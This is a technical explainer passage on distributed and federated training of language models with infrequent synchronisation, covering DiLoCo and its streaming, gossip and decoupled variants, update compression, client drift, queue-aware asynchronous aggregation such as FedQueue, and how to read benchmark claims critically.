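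Some reported running times are calculated. Charles and colleagues label their wall-clock times as idealised because they computed them from ideal computing and communication times. Douillard and colleagues tested what happens when extra chips join for half of the computation. DiLoCo took 0.75 times as long as usual with twice as many chips, and 0.62 times as long with four times as many. These are almost exactly the times one would calculate by assuming that the extra chips add no overhead. A buyer should ask whether the overhead was that small or was left out.

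Chip counts can also be simulated. Douillard and colleagues modelled goodput for up to 2.4 million chips, but their real runs used on the order of a thousand. They assumed that each chip would be interrupted once a year on average, an arbitrary value not taken from production records. Their simulation is good evidence of how the designs compare under the same failures, but weaker evidence of the goodput a real cluster would achieve.

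Stopping training early can change how methods rank. In the same paper, a 2-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored 54.4 on text tests after 26 billion tokens, slightly below the 55.1 of a data-parallel model. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the DiLoCo model was slightly ahead, at 64.9 to 64.5. Li and colleagues state that they aimed to show a working system and did not train to convergence, so their ranking of algorithms may not hold for longer runs.

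Results from small models don't reliably predict results for large ones, and the error can go either way. With eight copies, the loss gap that Charles and colleagues measured shrank from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion, so a small test would have made DiLoCo look worse than it is. They also calculated compute utilisation for models of 405 billion and 671 billion parameters but measured quality only up to 10 billion, and high utilisation on the largest models is of little use if quality suffers there.

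A test set can favour one site. Aurora held 58% of the chemistry examples, so a test set with the same mixture would mostly measure performance on Aurora's two tasks. The choice of test also matters when every site has similar data. After further training for practical use, one of the DiLoCo models that Douillard and colleagues tested scored higher than the data-parallel model on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), so either test alone would have been misleading.

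Finally, a benchmark may run with privacy protection switched off. Kotevska and colleagues warn that differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about its training data, can materially reduce the model's accuracy. They add that researchers have shown only in controlled settings that newer methods lose less accuracy. A federation that needs this protection should measure speed and quality at the strength of protection it intends to use.

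### A checklist for claimed results

1. Is the baseline a centralised run or a site training alone, and did it get the same model, computing and tuning?
2. Does the running time include queueing, start-up, transfers and recovery from failures?
3. How many real chips did the researchers use, and which figures come from a simulation or a formula?
4. Had the loss levelled off in both runs when the researchers compared them?
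5. How much larger is the model in the claim than the largest one they trained?
6. Do they report results for each site's own tasks as well as the average?
7. Were the privacy and security settings the ones that the federation would use in practice?

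## Training with infrequent synchronisation

Researchers developed the current methods for exchanging updates less often by first changing what the sites average in ordinary training, and then how the sites use the average.

### From averaging gradients to averaging weights

With M sites, each step of data-parallel training changes the shared weights w by the average of the gradients g_m that the sites compute on their own batches:

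w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

The result is the same as if one machine had processed all the batches together.

In federated averaging, each site instead starts a round from the shared weights, w_old, takes H steps by itself and ends with its own weights, w_m. The aggregator then averages them:

w_new = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M) / M

The aggregator can give sites with more data more weight in the average. When H is 1 and the sites take plain gradient steps, this is equivalent to data-parallel training, because averaging copies that each took one step from the same point equals taking the average step. With a larger H the two methods differ, because the sites compute their gradients at different weights from the second step onwards. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds with model averaging than with synchronised gradient steps.

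### DiLoCo's second optimiser

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication, changes how the aggregator uses the average. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, treat the average change in the weights over a round as if it were a gradient. They call it the outer gradient:

Δ = [(w_old − w₁) + (w_old − w₂) + … + (w_old − w_M)] / M

A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, then updates the shared weights with Nesterov momentum:

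v ← μv + Δ

w_new = w_old − η_out × (Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of past outer gradients, μ sets how much of that total carries over to the next round, and η_out is the outer learning rate. If μ is 0 and η_out is 1, the new weights are w_old − Δ, which is the plain average of the sites' weights, so federated averaging is a special case.

If a weight starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another, the outer gradient is the mean of the two decreases, 0.10 and 0.06, which is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. If the momentum v was 0.08 after the previous round, then with μ = 0.9 and η_out = 0.7 the new v is 0.152. The weight falls by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.152), or about 0.15, to 0.85.

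The example shows one reason why momentum can beat plain averaging. Averaging can never move a weight further than the site that moved it furthest, but momentum can if successive rounds move it in the same direction. Momentum also smooths out movements caused by the particular batches in one round. Douillard and colleagues found that Nesterov momentum with the settings above worked best as the outer step. Plain averaging performed poorly, and Adam, another common optimiser, was unstable. They hypothesise that Nesterov's correction helps because each outer gradient covers hundreds of steps. Charles and colleagues note that an outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for the method is mainly experimental.

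Within a round, each site uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Douillard and colleagues found that synchronising these too tripled the traffic without a significant gain, so each site keeps its own. DiLoCo also stores the old shared weights and the outer momentum, so it needs memory for five arrays the size of the model instead of three.

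The main experiment trained a 150-million-parameter model across eight sites that synchronised every 500 steps. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training on the same amount of data. A single site that took eight times as many steps used its data more efficiently than DiLoCo and reached 14.72, but it needed eight times as long.

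### A 70-billion-parameter model on a 10-gigabit link

At 16 bits per weight, the update for a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB, which takes 112 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds, the link can send and receive at full speed simultaneously, and the chips wait during each exchange. If the sites synchronise at every step, the chips work for 10 of every 122 seconds, or about 8% of the time.

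| Method | Sent per exchange | Sending time | Training time between exchanges | Chips busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 140 GB | 112 s | 10 s | 8% |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit | 140 GB | 112 s | 1,000 s | 90% |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 35 GB | 28 s | 1,000 s | 97% |

If the site has to finish uploading before it can download, the figures fall to 4%, 82% and 95%.

The result also depends on how fast the sites compute, and adding chips to a site makes its network connection matter more. If each site had ten times as many chips and could finish a step in one second, synchronising every 100 steps in 16-bit would keep the sites busy only 47% of the time. They would have to synchronise every 1,000 steps to get back to 90%.

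Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that larger models would need. For a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps, data-parallel training needed 268 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 90% of the time. DiLoCo needed 16 when it synchronised every 100 steps and about 6 when it synchronised every 300.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Basic DiLoCo uses the network in bursts. In the example, the link is full for 112 seconds and then idle for 1,000. An institution would have to pay for a fast link that it leaves idle most of the time, or disrupt other users of a shared link.

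Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. First, they split the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronise them at different steps. Each fragment is still sent once every H steps, so total traffic stays the same but the peak falls. With 24 fragments, one is sent about every four steps. Each is 5.8 GB in 16-bit and takes 4.7 seconds to send in the example.

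Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, the site runs the outer step on it and then mixes the result with its own newer weights:

w ← αw_local + (1 − α)w_shared

Sending the model in fragments makes this overlap practical. In the example, exchanging the whole model within one 10-second step would require a link of 112 gigabits per second, but exchanging one fragment would require less than 5. The chips would then hardly wait for the network. However, the shared weights are slightly out of date when they arrive. On a 500-million-parameter model, the loss rose by less than 0.2% with delays of up to 10 steps, and the researchers advise a limit of five.

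Third, the sites send their updates in 4-bit form. This reduces total traffic, which the other two changes do not.

With the full method, a 1-billion-parameter model trained across two sites, which synchronised each fragment every 100 steps, reached the same loss as data-parallel training (2.45) after 250 billion tokens. The sites exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. The model scored slightly higher than the data-parallel one on a common-sense test (54.2 against 53.9) and lower on a set of school science questions (41.9 against 44.2). The run would take 8.75 hours on a 1-gigabit link, compared with 1,097 hours for data-parallel training, but these times were calculated rather than measured.

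They also found that freezing the layers not due for the next exchange raised the loss by 20%, so sites should keep training all the layers. Four sites reached a loss of 2.47 after 250 billion tokens, slightly worse than two sites, and the gap was wider in shorter runs. The extra memory is less of a problem, because a site can keep most of the outer optimiser's data in ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time. They estimate that this adds about 2% to accelerator memory use for a 100-billion-parameter model.

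### Compressing the updates

Quantisation means sending each number with fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit format uses one bit for the sign of each change and three for its approximate size. The sites still use 32-bit arithmetic to add up the updates they receive. If a central aggregator does the adding, it has to either round the average again before returning it or send it back with more bits. In tests on the 500-million-parameter model, going from 32 bits to 4 did not hurt quality.

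With sparsification, a site sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest, and the rest are treated as zero. The site must also send the position of each number, which takes 37 bits for a model with 70 billion weights. Sending the largest 1% of the values in 16-bit with their positions therefore takes about 4.6 GB, which is 30 times less than the full update rather than 100 times less. In the Streaming DiLoCo tests, dropping values hurt quality significantly more than lowering precision did, especially when the values were chosen at random. In the original DiLoCo experiments, however, dropping half of the values by a rule based on their signs raised perplexity by only 0.4%, and dropping three-quarters raised it by 1.7%.

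In low-rank compression, a site approximates the update to an m × n table of neural network weights by the product of two thin tables, one m × r and the other r × n. It then sends r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For an 8,192 × 8,192 table and r = 32, that is 128 times fewer. But the average of several such updates usually needs a larger r, so the aggregator must compress it again or send something larger.

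All three methods lose information, and small changes can disappear completely. Suppose a weight should move by 0.04 in every round, but the format rounds to the nearest 0.1. The site would send zero each time and the weight would never move. Error feedback fixes this by having each site keep what the compression left out and add it to its next update:

u = update + e

send C(u)

e ← u − C(u)

Here C is the compression and e is the stored error, which starts at zero. In the example, the site sends 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0 over five rounds. The total is 0.2, the same as five moves of 0.04. The site must store an error array as large as the model from one round to the next. That is easy for a hospital or laboratory that takes part in every round but not for a phone that joins once.

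### How quality changes with model size and number of sites

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on evenly split web text. They used one, two, four or eight copies, synchronised them every 30 steps, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter in total, so adding copies added no data. In the original DiLoCo experiments, each extra site brought more data and computing. The researchers then fitted formulas to their results and used them to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

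The table gives the difference in loss from data-parallel training, where a positive number means that DiLoCo was worse.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More sites make the result worse. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow. This holds across the seven model sizes they tuned but is less clear for larger models. With four copies of the model, the gap with data-parallel training stopped shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters. Their fitted curves predicted that four copies would slightly outperform data-parallel training at 10 billion parameters, but the measured loss was 0.3% higher.

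Imperfect settings could explain the mismatch, because the researchers did not tune the two largest models directly. At 10 billion parameters, a single copy reached a loss of 2.086 with settings from one formula and 2.103 with settings from another, a 0.8% difference that is larger than any gap between methods in the last row of the table. The study is strong evidence that two to four sites can match data-parallel training to within a fraction of a percent on this kind of data. It is weaker evidence for eight, because the researchers trained no model above 2.4 billion parameters across eight sites.

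Charles and colleagues also varied the number of steps between exchanges from 1 to 300. Using the outer optimiser at every step gave the worst results. With more than one step between exchanges, the loss rose as exchanges became rarer, though less so for larger models. In the Streaming DiLoCo tests at 1 billion parameters, going from 30 to 100 steps also raised the loss, from 2.48 to 2.50 with two sites and from 2.50 to 2.53 with four. The best outer learning rate rises with both the number of sites and the number of steps between exchanges, so a federation that changes either should tune it again.

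### A model that did badly after fine-tuning

Most of these studies stop at pretraining. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) also studied the later stages of training in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They used nanochat, a small open-source program for building a chatbot, to train eight copies of a model with about 550 million parameters. The copies synchronised every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps in the two later stages, which taught the model to hold a conversation and answer questions.

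After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on CORE, a set of language tests, compared with 0.207 for the data-parallel model. The gap was much larger after fine-tuning, when the DiLoCo model scored 0.016 on a combined chat benchmark and the data-parallel model scored 0.119. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the DiLoCo model got 24.7%, about what guessing would give, and the data-parallel model got 33.0%. Acker and colleagues also tried pretraining with DiLoCo and then switching to data-parallel training for the later stages. The model did no better, so they concluded that DiLoCo had done lasting damage by letting the copies' internal representations drift apart.

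The result is a serious warning, but the explanation is unproven. Acker and colleagues did not measure the internal representations, and their DiLoCo model may have been undertrained. It finished pretraining with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of copies, though with different data and more frequent exchanges. Acker and colleagues took their settings from that study but trained partly with another optimiser, Muon, so the settings may have been a poor fit.

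This problem may not be general. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, a later version designed to cope with slow and failed sites, the fine-tuned model had mixed results but did not collapse in this way. A federation that intends to fine-tune its model should still compare the fine-tuned versions before committing to a long run, because a small difference in pretraining loss may become a larger difference in performance after fine-tuning.

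### Gossip instead of a global average

DiLoCo still needs every site to take part in computing one exact average. If the sites pass data around in a ring, the slowest link limits the speed of the exchange, and one broken link can abort it. In gossip methods, each site averages with only a few others. The sites' models never match exactly, but a failed exchange only makes them differ somewhat more.

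The simplest version pairs the sites at random in each round. With M sites, each round reduces the expected squared distance between a site and the overall average to (M − 2) / (2(M − 1)) of its previous value, or 43% for eight sites.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits the exchange between sites into two parts. The first averages the weights from the end of the previous round and runs in the background while the sites train. The second averages the latest outer gradients, and the sites wait for it to finish. Each part can involve all the sites, random pairs of sites, or none. Ordinary DiLoCo has only the second part, with all the sites.

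In the background part, each site starts the next round from its own latest weights, whereas the overlap in Streaming DiLoCo gives a site shared weights that are a few steps old. A site's own weights are up to date but differ slightly from those at other sites, which the researchers call extra noise rather than staleness.

They also calculated how far apart the sites can get, under simplifying assumptions that include plain gradient steps. The expected squared distance between two sites is at most 2η²σ²HF, where σ² measures the noise in the gradients and F depends on how the sites exchange data:

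F = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the disagreement that remain after the background part and the waiting part, so 0 means a perfect average and 1 means no exchange. With a full background average and no waiting part, F is 2, compared with 1 for ordinary DiLoCo, so removing all the waiting doubles the bound on disagreement. If the sites use random pairs for both parts, F is greater than 2.

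For models of up to about a billion parameters trained over slow links, Koneputugodage and colleagues report much higher chip utilisation than DiLoCo and better tolerance of failed communication, with comparable or nearly the same training progress. They did not compress the updates, so compression could add further savings. The method appeals to institutions because no single server or link can hold up the run, but the version with the least disagreement between sites still averages across all of them in the background.

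Their bound has no term for differences between the sites' data, which are the main difficulty for most institutions.

### Client drift

Client drift happens when local models diverge because sites train for a long time on different data between exchanges. Each site's model moves towards weights that fit its own data, and the average of those weights may not fit any site's data well.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the problem. Site A's loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Site B's is ½ × 9(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and nine times as steep. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 9, because moving away from 10 costs B much more than moving away from 0 costs A. If both sites train with a learning rate of 0.1 and the aggregator averages their weights, the shared weight settles at a value that depends on the number of local steps:

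| Local steps per round | Where the shared weight settles | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 62.2 |

With 50 local steps, each site nearly reaches its own best value in every round, and the average lands halfway between those values. More rounds do not help, since each one ends in the same place. DiLoCo's momentum does not help either, because it stops moving the weight only when the outer gradient is zero, which happens at the same point.

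The simplest remedy is to take fewer or smaller local steps between synchronisations. Both changes bring the result closer to that of data-parallel training, but fewer steps increase traffic and smaller steps slow learning.

Control variates correct each local step for the way the site's data differ from everyone else's. Site m keeps an estimate c_m of its own typical gradient and receives c, the average of these estimates over all the sites. Its local step becomes:

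w ← w − η(g_m − c_m + c)

At w = 9 in the example, A's gradient is +9 and B's is −9. If the estimates are accurate, c and each site's corrected gradient are 0, so the shared weight stays at 9 however many steps the sites take. SCAFFOLD is the best-known method of this kind. Its usual form doubles the traffic because the sites exchange the estimates as well as the weights. The estimates also become less accurate as the model changes during a long round.

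In FedProx, each site adds a proximal term, (λ/2)(w − w_old)², to its own loss to penalise moving far from the shared weights. In the example, if the sites train until they stop improving, the shared weight settles at 6.4 with λ = 1 and at 8.4 with λ = 10, compared with 5 without the penalty. The proximal term needs no extra traffic, but it only reduces the bias, and a strong penalty slows progress in each round.

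The example is harsher than real training in one respect, because a large model has billions of weights and two sites may be able to fit their data by changing mostly different ones. Douillard and colleagues suggested in the original DiLoCo work that averaging weights across sites causes less interference in larger models, which would fit the shrinking gaps in the scaling study.

### From web text to specialised institutions

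The scaling-law and Streaming DiLoCo results come from model copies trained on random shares of the same web text. These shares differ only by chance, so the copies should not drift far apart. The results apply well to one company with several data centres or to an open project that trains on public text, but they are not direct evidence for a group of hospitals.

The original DiLoCo experiments included a harder case, in which Douillard and colleagues used a pretrained model to sort web text into clusters of similar documents and gave each site one cluster. The model learned faster at first with random shares of the data, but final perplexity was nearly the same, at 15.02 for the clusters and 15.08 for the random shares. With the clustered data, synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, so drift was mild by this test.

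However, the clusters differed only mildly. All came from one collection of web pages, in one format and cleaned in the same way. In most runs the sites also started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps on the full mixture, although starting from scratch did little harm. The researchers measured quality on the mixture as a whole, so the results do not show whether a site with unusual data was worse off.

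Sorting web pages by topic does not reproduce all the ways institutions can differ. One hospital may write its notes in German and another in French. A site with 50 times as many records as its neighbour will dominate any average weighted by number of examples. The hardest differences to handle are contradictions, such as the mismatched units and definitions that data contracts are meant to prevent. The same input has two correct outputs, and neither control variates nor a proximal term can make one shared model give both. The sites have to resolve these conflicts before training or keep part of the model separate at each site.

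A federation can estimate drift before a full run. The sites can train a small model on their real data with 10, 100 and 500 local steps per round, using the same total number of tokens each time, and measure the loss on each site's held-out records. If any site's loss rises steeply with the number of local steps, the federation can shorten the rounds or try a correction.

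## Slow sites, failed sites and batch queues

Federated averaging and DiLoCo let sites train alone for hundreds of steps, but in their basic form the aggregator still waits for every site before it updates the shared model. A round therefore lasts as long as its slowest site takes:

round time = the largest value, over all sites, of (queue wait + training time + transfer time)

Older chips or a slower link delay a site by about the same amount in every round, so developers can plan for them by giving that site fewer local steps. Queue waits are much harder to plan for, because a supercomputer's scheduler starts a job only when enough nodes are free and no other job has higher priority. The median wait on Polaris for jobs of 64 nodes or more was over 100 hours. If Li and colleagues had not reserved nodes on the four supercomputers, each of their eight rounds could have waited that long, and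 the run would have taken more than a month.

Small jobs start much sooner. *FedQueue* (Li, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports waits for two-node jobs on the same four supercomputers. The median wait ranged from 8 minutes on Polaris to 17 on Aurora, and the 90th percentile ranged from 20 to 28 minutes. If the waits are independent, at least one site would exceed its 90th percentile in 34% of rounds with four sites and 65% with ten.

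If sites keep their nodes between rounds, the chips sit idle until the last site reports. If each site's job ends when its training does, other users get the nodes and the federation loses only time, but every site has to queue again for the next round.

### Combining updates as they arrive

The aggregator can avoid the wait by updating the shared model before all sites have reported. A slow site then returns an update computed from an old version of the model. The update's staleness is the number of versions the aggregator has produced since the one the site started from. If a site starts from version 12 and the aggregator has reached version 15 when the update arrives, the staleness is 3. A stale update can still help, but the site computed it from weights that the shared model no longer has, so it may repeat or undo other sites' progress.

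FedAsync, a fully asynchronous method, applies each site's weights as soon as they arrive and gives stale ones less influence:

w ← (1 − a) × w + a × w_m, where a = α / (1 + staleness)

With α = 0.5, the shared model moves halfway towards a fresh set of weights but only an eighth of the way towards one with a staleness of 3. FedBuff collects a fixed number of updates, such as two or three, and applies them together, which reduces the effect of any one site's peculiarities. FedCompass measures how fast each site computes and gives faster sites more local steps, so updates arrive at about the same time and few become stale.

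Asynchronous methods can bias the shared model towards fast sites. In the earlier example of client drift, the best weight is 0 for site A's data and 10 for site B's. Suppose each site always trains until it reaches its own best weight, and the aggregator moves the shared weight halfway towards each one it receives. If the sites take turns, the shared weight averages 5 over time. If A sends three updates for every one from B, the average falls to 2.5, although neither site's data have changed.

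Discounting stale updates makes this worse because the slow site's updates are the stale ones. With FedAsync's formula, the average in the example falls to about 0.9. The discount protects the model from outdated updates but also reduces the influence of data that only the slow site has.

### Four methods in real queues

Li and colleagues compared these methods on Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter. Each site used two nodes and submitted every local round to the ordinary queue, with no reservations. Each method had 17,000 seconds (about 4.7 hours) and 40 local rounds in total to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks that differed by site. The table gives the number of local rounds each site completed and the final loss on all the tasks.

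| Method | Aurora | Polaris | Frontier | Perlmutter | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedCompass | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 0.4345 |
| Federated averaging | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.4549 |
| FedBuff | 5 | 8 | 17 | 10 | 0.4987 |
| FedAsync | 6 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 0.5381 |
| *Share of the training examples* | *58%* | *2%* | *4%* | *36%* | |

FedCompass's final loss was 4.5% lower than federated averaging's, 12.9% lower than FedBuff's and 19.3% lower than FedAsync's. Li and colleagues conclude that accounting for differences in speed works better than merely tolerating late updates. The round counts under FedBuff fit that explanation. Frontier, which held 4% of the examples, completed 17 of the 40 rounds, while Aurora, which held 58%, completed five. But these counts overstate the imbalance, because the researchers initially set the number of steps per round in proportion to each site's data, so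 Aurora's rounds were longer.

Federated averaging came second even though it waited for every site. When each site holds different data, regular contributions from all of them may help more than the time saved by not waiting. FedAsync was the fastest to reach a loss of 1.0, in 21 minutes compared with 38 for federated averaging, but the slowest to reach 0.6, so it would have ranked first in a shorter experiment. The 4.5% gap between the two leading methods is less certain than the larger gaps, because the study reports only one run of each method and queues change from day to day.

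### Planning around the queue

FedCompass plans around how fast a site computes, but it does not model how long the site's job will wait to start. FedQueue adds a forecast of that wait. Its aggregator works to a fixed timetable, with a cutoff every 20 or 40 minutes in the supercomputer tests. After each job, it updates the forecast q̂ for that site from the wait q that the site reports:

q̂ ← (1 − α) × q̂ + α × q

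With α = 0.5, the new forecast is halfway between the old one and the latest wait. The aggregator then works out how long the site should train:

training time = time between cutoffs − q̂ − δ

Here δ is a safety margin of one or two minutes. Each site's number of local steps is its training time multiplied by its measured speed. Sites that take more steps use a proportionally smaller learning rate, so they do not move the shared model further than the others do.

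Suppose the cutoffs are 40 minutes apart, the forecast wait is 17 minutes and the margin δ is 2, so the site trains for 21 minutes. If the job waits 25 minutes, the update arrives after 46 minutes and misses the cutoff by 6. An update is on time if the wait exceeds the forecast by no more than δ. The aggregator keeps the late update for the next cutoff and multiplies its weight by 1 / (1 + 0.5 × staleness), which is two-thirds here. The new forecast is 21 minutes, so the site trains for only 17 in the next round.

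Li, Dey and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if staleness stays within a limit. For a fixed learning rate η, their bound contains an error that more rounds do not remove, proportional to:

η × E × (L²τ² + G² + σ²)

E is the largest number of local steps, τ is the maximum staleness, and L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. G measures how much the sites' gradients differ, and σ measures the noise in them. The staleness term grows with the square of τ, so the method is designed to keep updates at most one round late. The cutoff does not reduce G, so sites with very different data still cause drift.

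In the supercomputer tests, 12 of the 44 jobs missed their cutoff, each by a single round. Aurora and Polaris each had four misses in ten jobs, while Frontier and Perlmutter each had two in twelve. Forecast errors were small compared with the time between cutoffs, with standard deviations of 39 to 114 seconds, but only after the researchers excluded one or two unusually long waits at each site.

### How large are FedQueue's gains?

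Li, Dey and colleagues report a loss 20.5% better than that of the other methods on the four supercomputers. The table shows how many minutes each method took to reach a given loss, with a limit of 283 minutes.

| Method | Loss of 1.0 | Loss of 0.6 | Loss of 0.4 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedQueue, 40-minute rounds | 45 | 89 | 281 | 0.3658 |
| FedQueue, 20-minute rounds | 47 | 120 | 262 | 0.3947 |
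| FedCompass | 24 | 121 | Not reached | 0.4345 |
| Federated averaging | 38 | 158 | Not reached | 0.4549 |
| FedBuff | 26 | 155 | Not reached | 0.4987 |
| FedAsync | 21 | 185 | Not reached | 0.5381 |

The 20.5% matches the average improvement of both FedQueue versions over all four baselines. FedQueue improved on FedCompass, the strongest baseline, by 9% with 20-minute rounds and 16% with 40-minute rounds. FedQueue started slowly because it first had to learn how long the queues were.

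The competing methods' final losses match those in the earlier queued experiment to four decimal places, which suggests that the researchers reused those runs. If so, FedQueue faced different queue conditions from the other methods. The researchers tried to make conditions comparable by running every method at similar times of day, but several repetitions on different days would be a stronger test.

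The second headline figure, a reduction of up to 60% in time to target, comes from a simulation in which four sites trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with artificial and highly variable queue delays. FedQueue reached 95% accuracy in 155 seconds, which was 60% less time than FedAsync (384 seconds) and 34% to 39% less than the other three methods. The Department of Energy's *FedQueue* (2026), a one-page project summary, gives the more cautious figure of 34%.

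Kotevska and colleagues repeat the gains as 20% and 60% over all four rivals, which overstates the second. Their appendix on reproducing the results also attributes both figures to a simulation on a single machine, with queue delays drawn from real records at the supercomputer centres. This conflicts with Li, Dey and colleagues, who list the jobs they submitted at each of the four sites and describe the simulated delays as artificial. Their account is more detailed and probably more reliable for the 20.5% gain. Either way, nobody has demonstrated the 60% gain for a language model on real machines.

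The simulations help to explain which parts of the method matter. Without the running forecast, reaching 85% accuracy on the digits took 117 seconds instead of 27. Removing the discount for late updates lowered final accuracy from 96.6% to 87.2%. On a harder image test, FedQueue was the only method to reach 45% accuracy when the sites' data differed, but it was slower than federated averaging when the data were similar.

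Two-node jobs are also an easier case than the large jobs a serious training run would need. FedQueue can shorten a site's training to fit a 17-minute wait into a 40-minute round. With a 100-hour wait, it would need either a reservation or rounds lasting several days. FedQueue also does not model failed jobs, so the aggregator treats a crashed job as a late one, even though its update will never arrive.

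### Training through hardware failures

Failures become routine as the number of chips grows. Even the reserved run on the four supercomputers lost a node on Polaris. If chips fail independently, the system's average time between failures is one chip's average divided by the number of chips. At one failure per chip per year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average.

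Conventional data-parallel training stops whenever a chip fails. An elastic version drops the affected group of chips and continues with a smaller batch, but all the remaining chips pause while the system reconfigures. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the chips into independent groups called learners, so that a failure interrupts only one of them. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data and never waits for the others.

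A synchroniser running on ordinary processors (CPUs) plays the part of the aggregator. It holds the shared weights and the outer optimiser's data, and it works on one of 24 fragments of the model at a time. After every training step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser goes through the following steps:

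1. It waits for a minimum number of learners to report, called the quorum. In most of the tests the quorum was one.
2. It waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that other learners can join.
3. It fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and runs the outer step.
4. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which have kept training in the meantime and now overwrite their own copy.

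The grace window uses only spare time. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the system allows two steps for the exchange, the exchange has 20 seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 4 seconds and combining and sending the fragment takes 6, 10 seconds are left, and the window can use most of them without delaying any site.

The synchroniser gives each learner a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

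A learner that processed the same number of tokens per step but took half as many steps gets half the weight. If a learner lost half its chips and therefore processed half as many tokens in each step, it gets a quarter of the weight. The formula gives more weight to updates from large batches, whose gradients are less noisy. An offline learner gets a weight of zero. After a long failure, it copies an up-to-date state from another learner and rejoins.

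The researchers simulated failures at one interruption per chip per year and calculated goodput, the share of allocated time spent on useful steps:

| Simulated chips | Average time between failures | Elastic data-parallel | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 40% | 80% |

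Splitting 1.2 million chips evenly among eight learners gives each one 150,000. Each learner fails as often as a separate system of that size, so the eight together have the same goodput as one 150,000-chip system.

To test how failures affect model quality, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and shrank the batches to match simulated chip losses. At the failure rate for 1.2 million chips, eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data-parallel training. The difference on images is about as large as the variation between data-parallel runs with different failure rates. Without simulated failures, the two approaches also performed similarly at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

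In the earlier test of learners with different speeds, a quorum of one cut the average image score by about a third until the researchers added the grace window. The test mixed two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% variation. Without the window, only one learner was usually ready, so the synchroniser ran the outer step on that learner's changes alone.

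These results apply to one owner with trusted machines, simulated failures and models of at most 9 billion parameters. The design also assumes that the synchroniser stays up. That is reasonable for CPUs in a well-run data centre, but in a federation the synchroniser would be a single point of failure.

### When the learners belong to different institutions

Decoupled DiLoCo can ignore a missing learner because the others train on similar data. If a hospital with the only paediatric records in a federation goes offline, no other site can supply similar data, and the shared model drifts towards the data of the remaining sites. A federation should therefore monitor the loss on each site's own data, and it may need a rule that a round counts only if certain sites take part.

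The weighting formula also has to change. It gives more weight to sites with more computing power, so a site with many chips and ordinary data would outweigh one with few chips and rare data. It also relies on the learners' own reports. A site that claimed to have processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps would get four times the weight. Institutions can avoid both problems by agreeing on fixed weights in advance and reducing them only for lateness, up to a set limit. FedQueue already gives each site a fixed weight, though its forecasts still depend on the waits that sites report.

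A learner that recovers by copying another learner's state receives weights that the other site has just trained on its private data. Between institutions, a returning site should start from the shared model instead. The connections also have to change, because Decoupled DiLoCo's synchroniser fetches fragments from the learners and many institutions' firewalls block requests from outside. In the system Kotevska and colleagues describe, which links three US nuclear security laboratories, each site opens the connection to the server itself.

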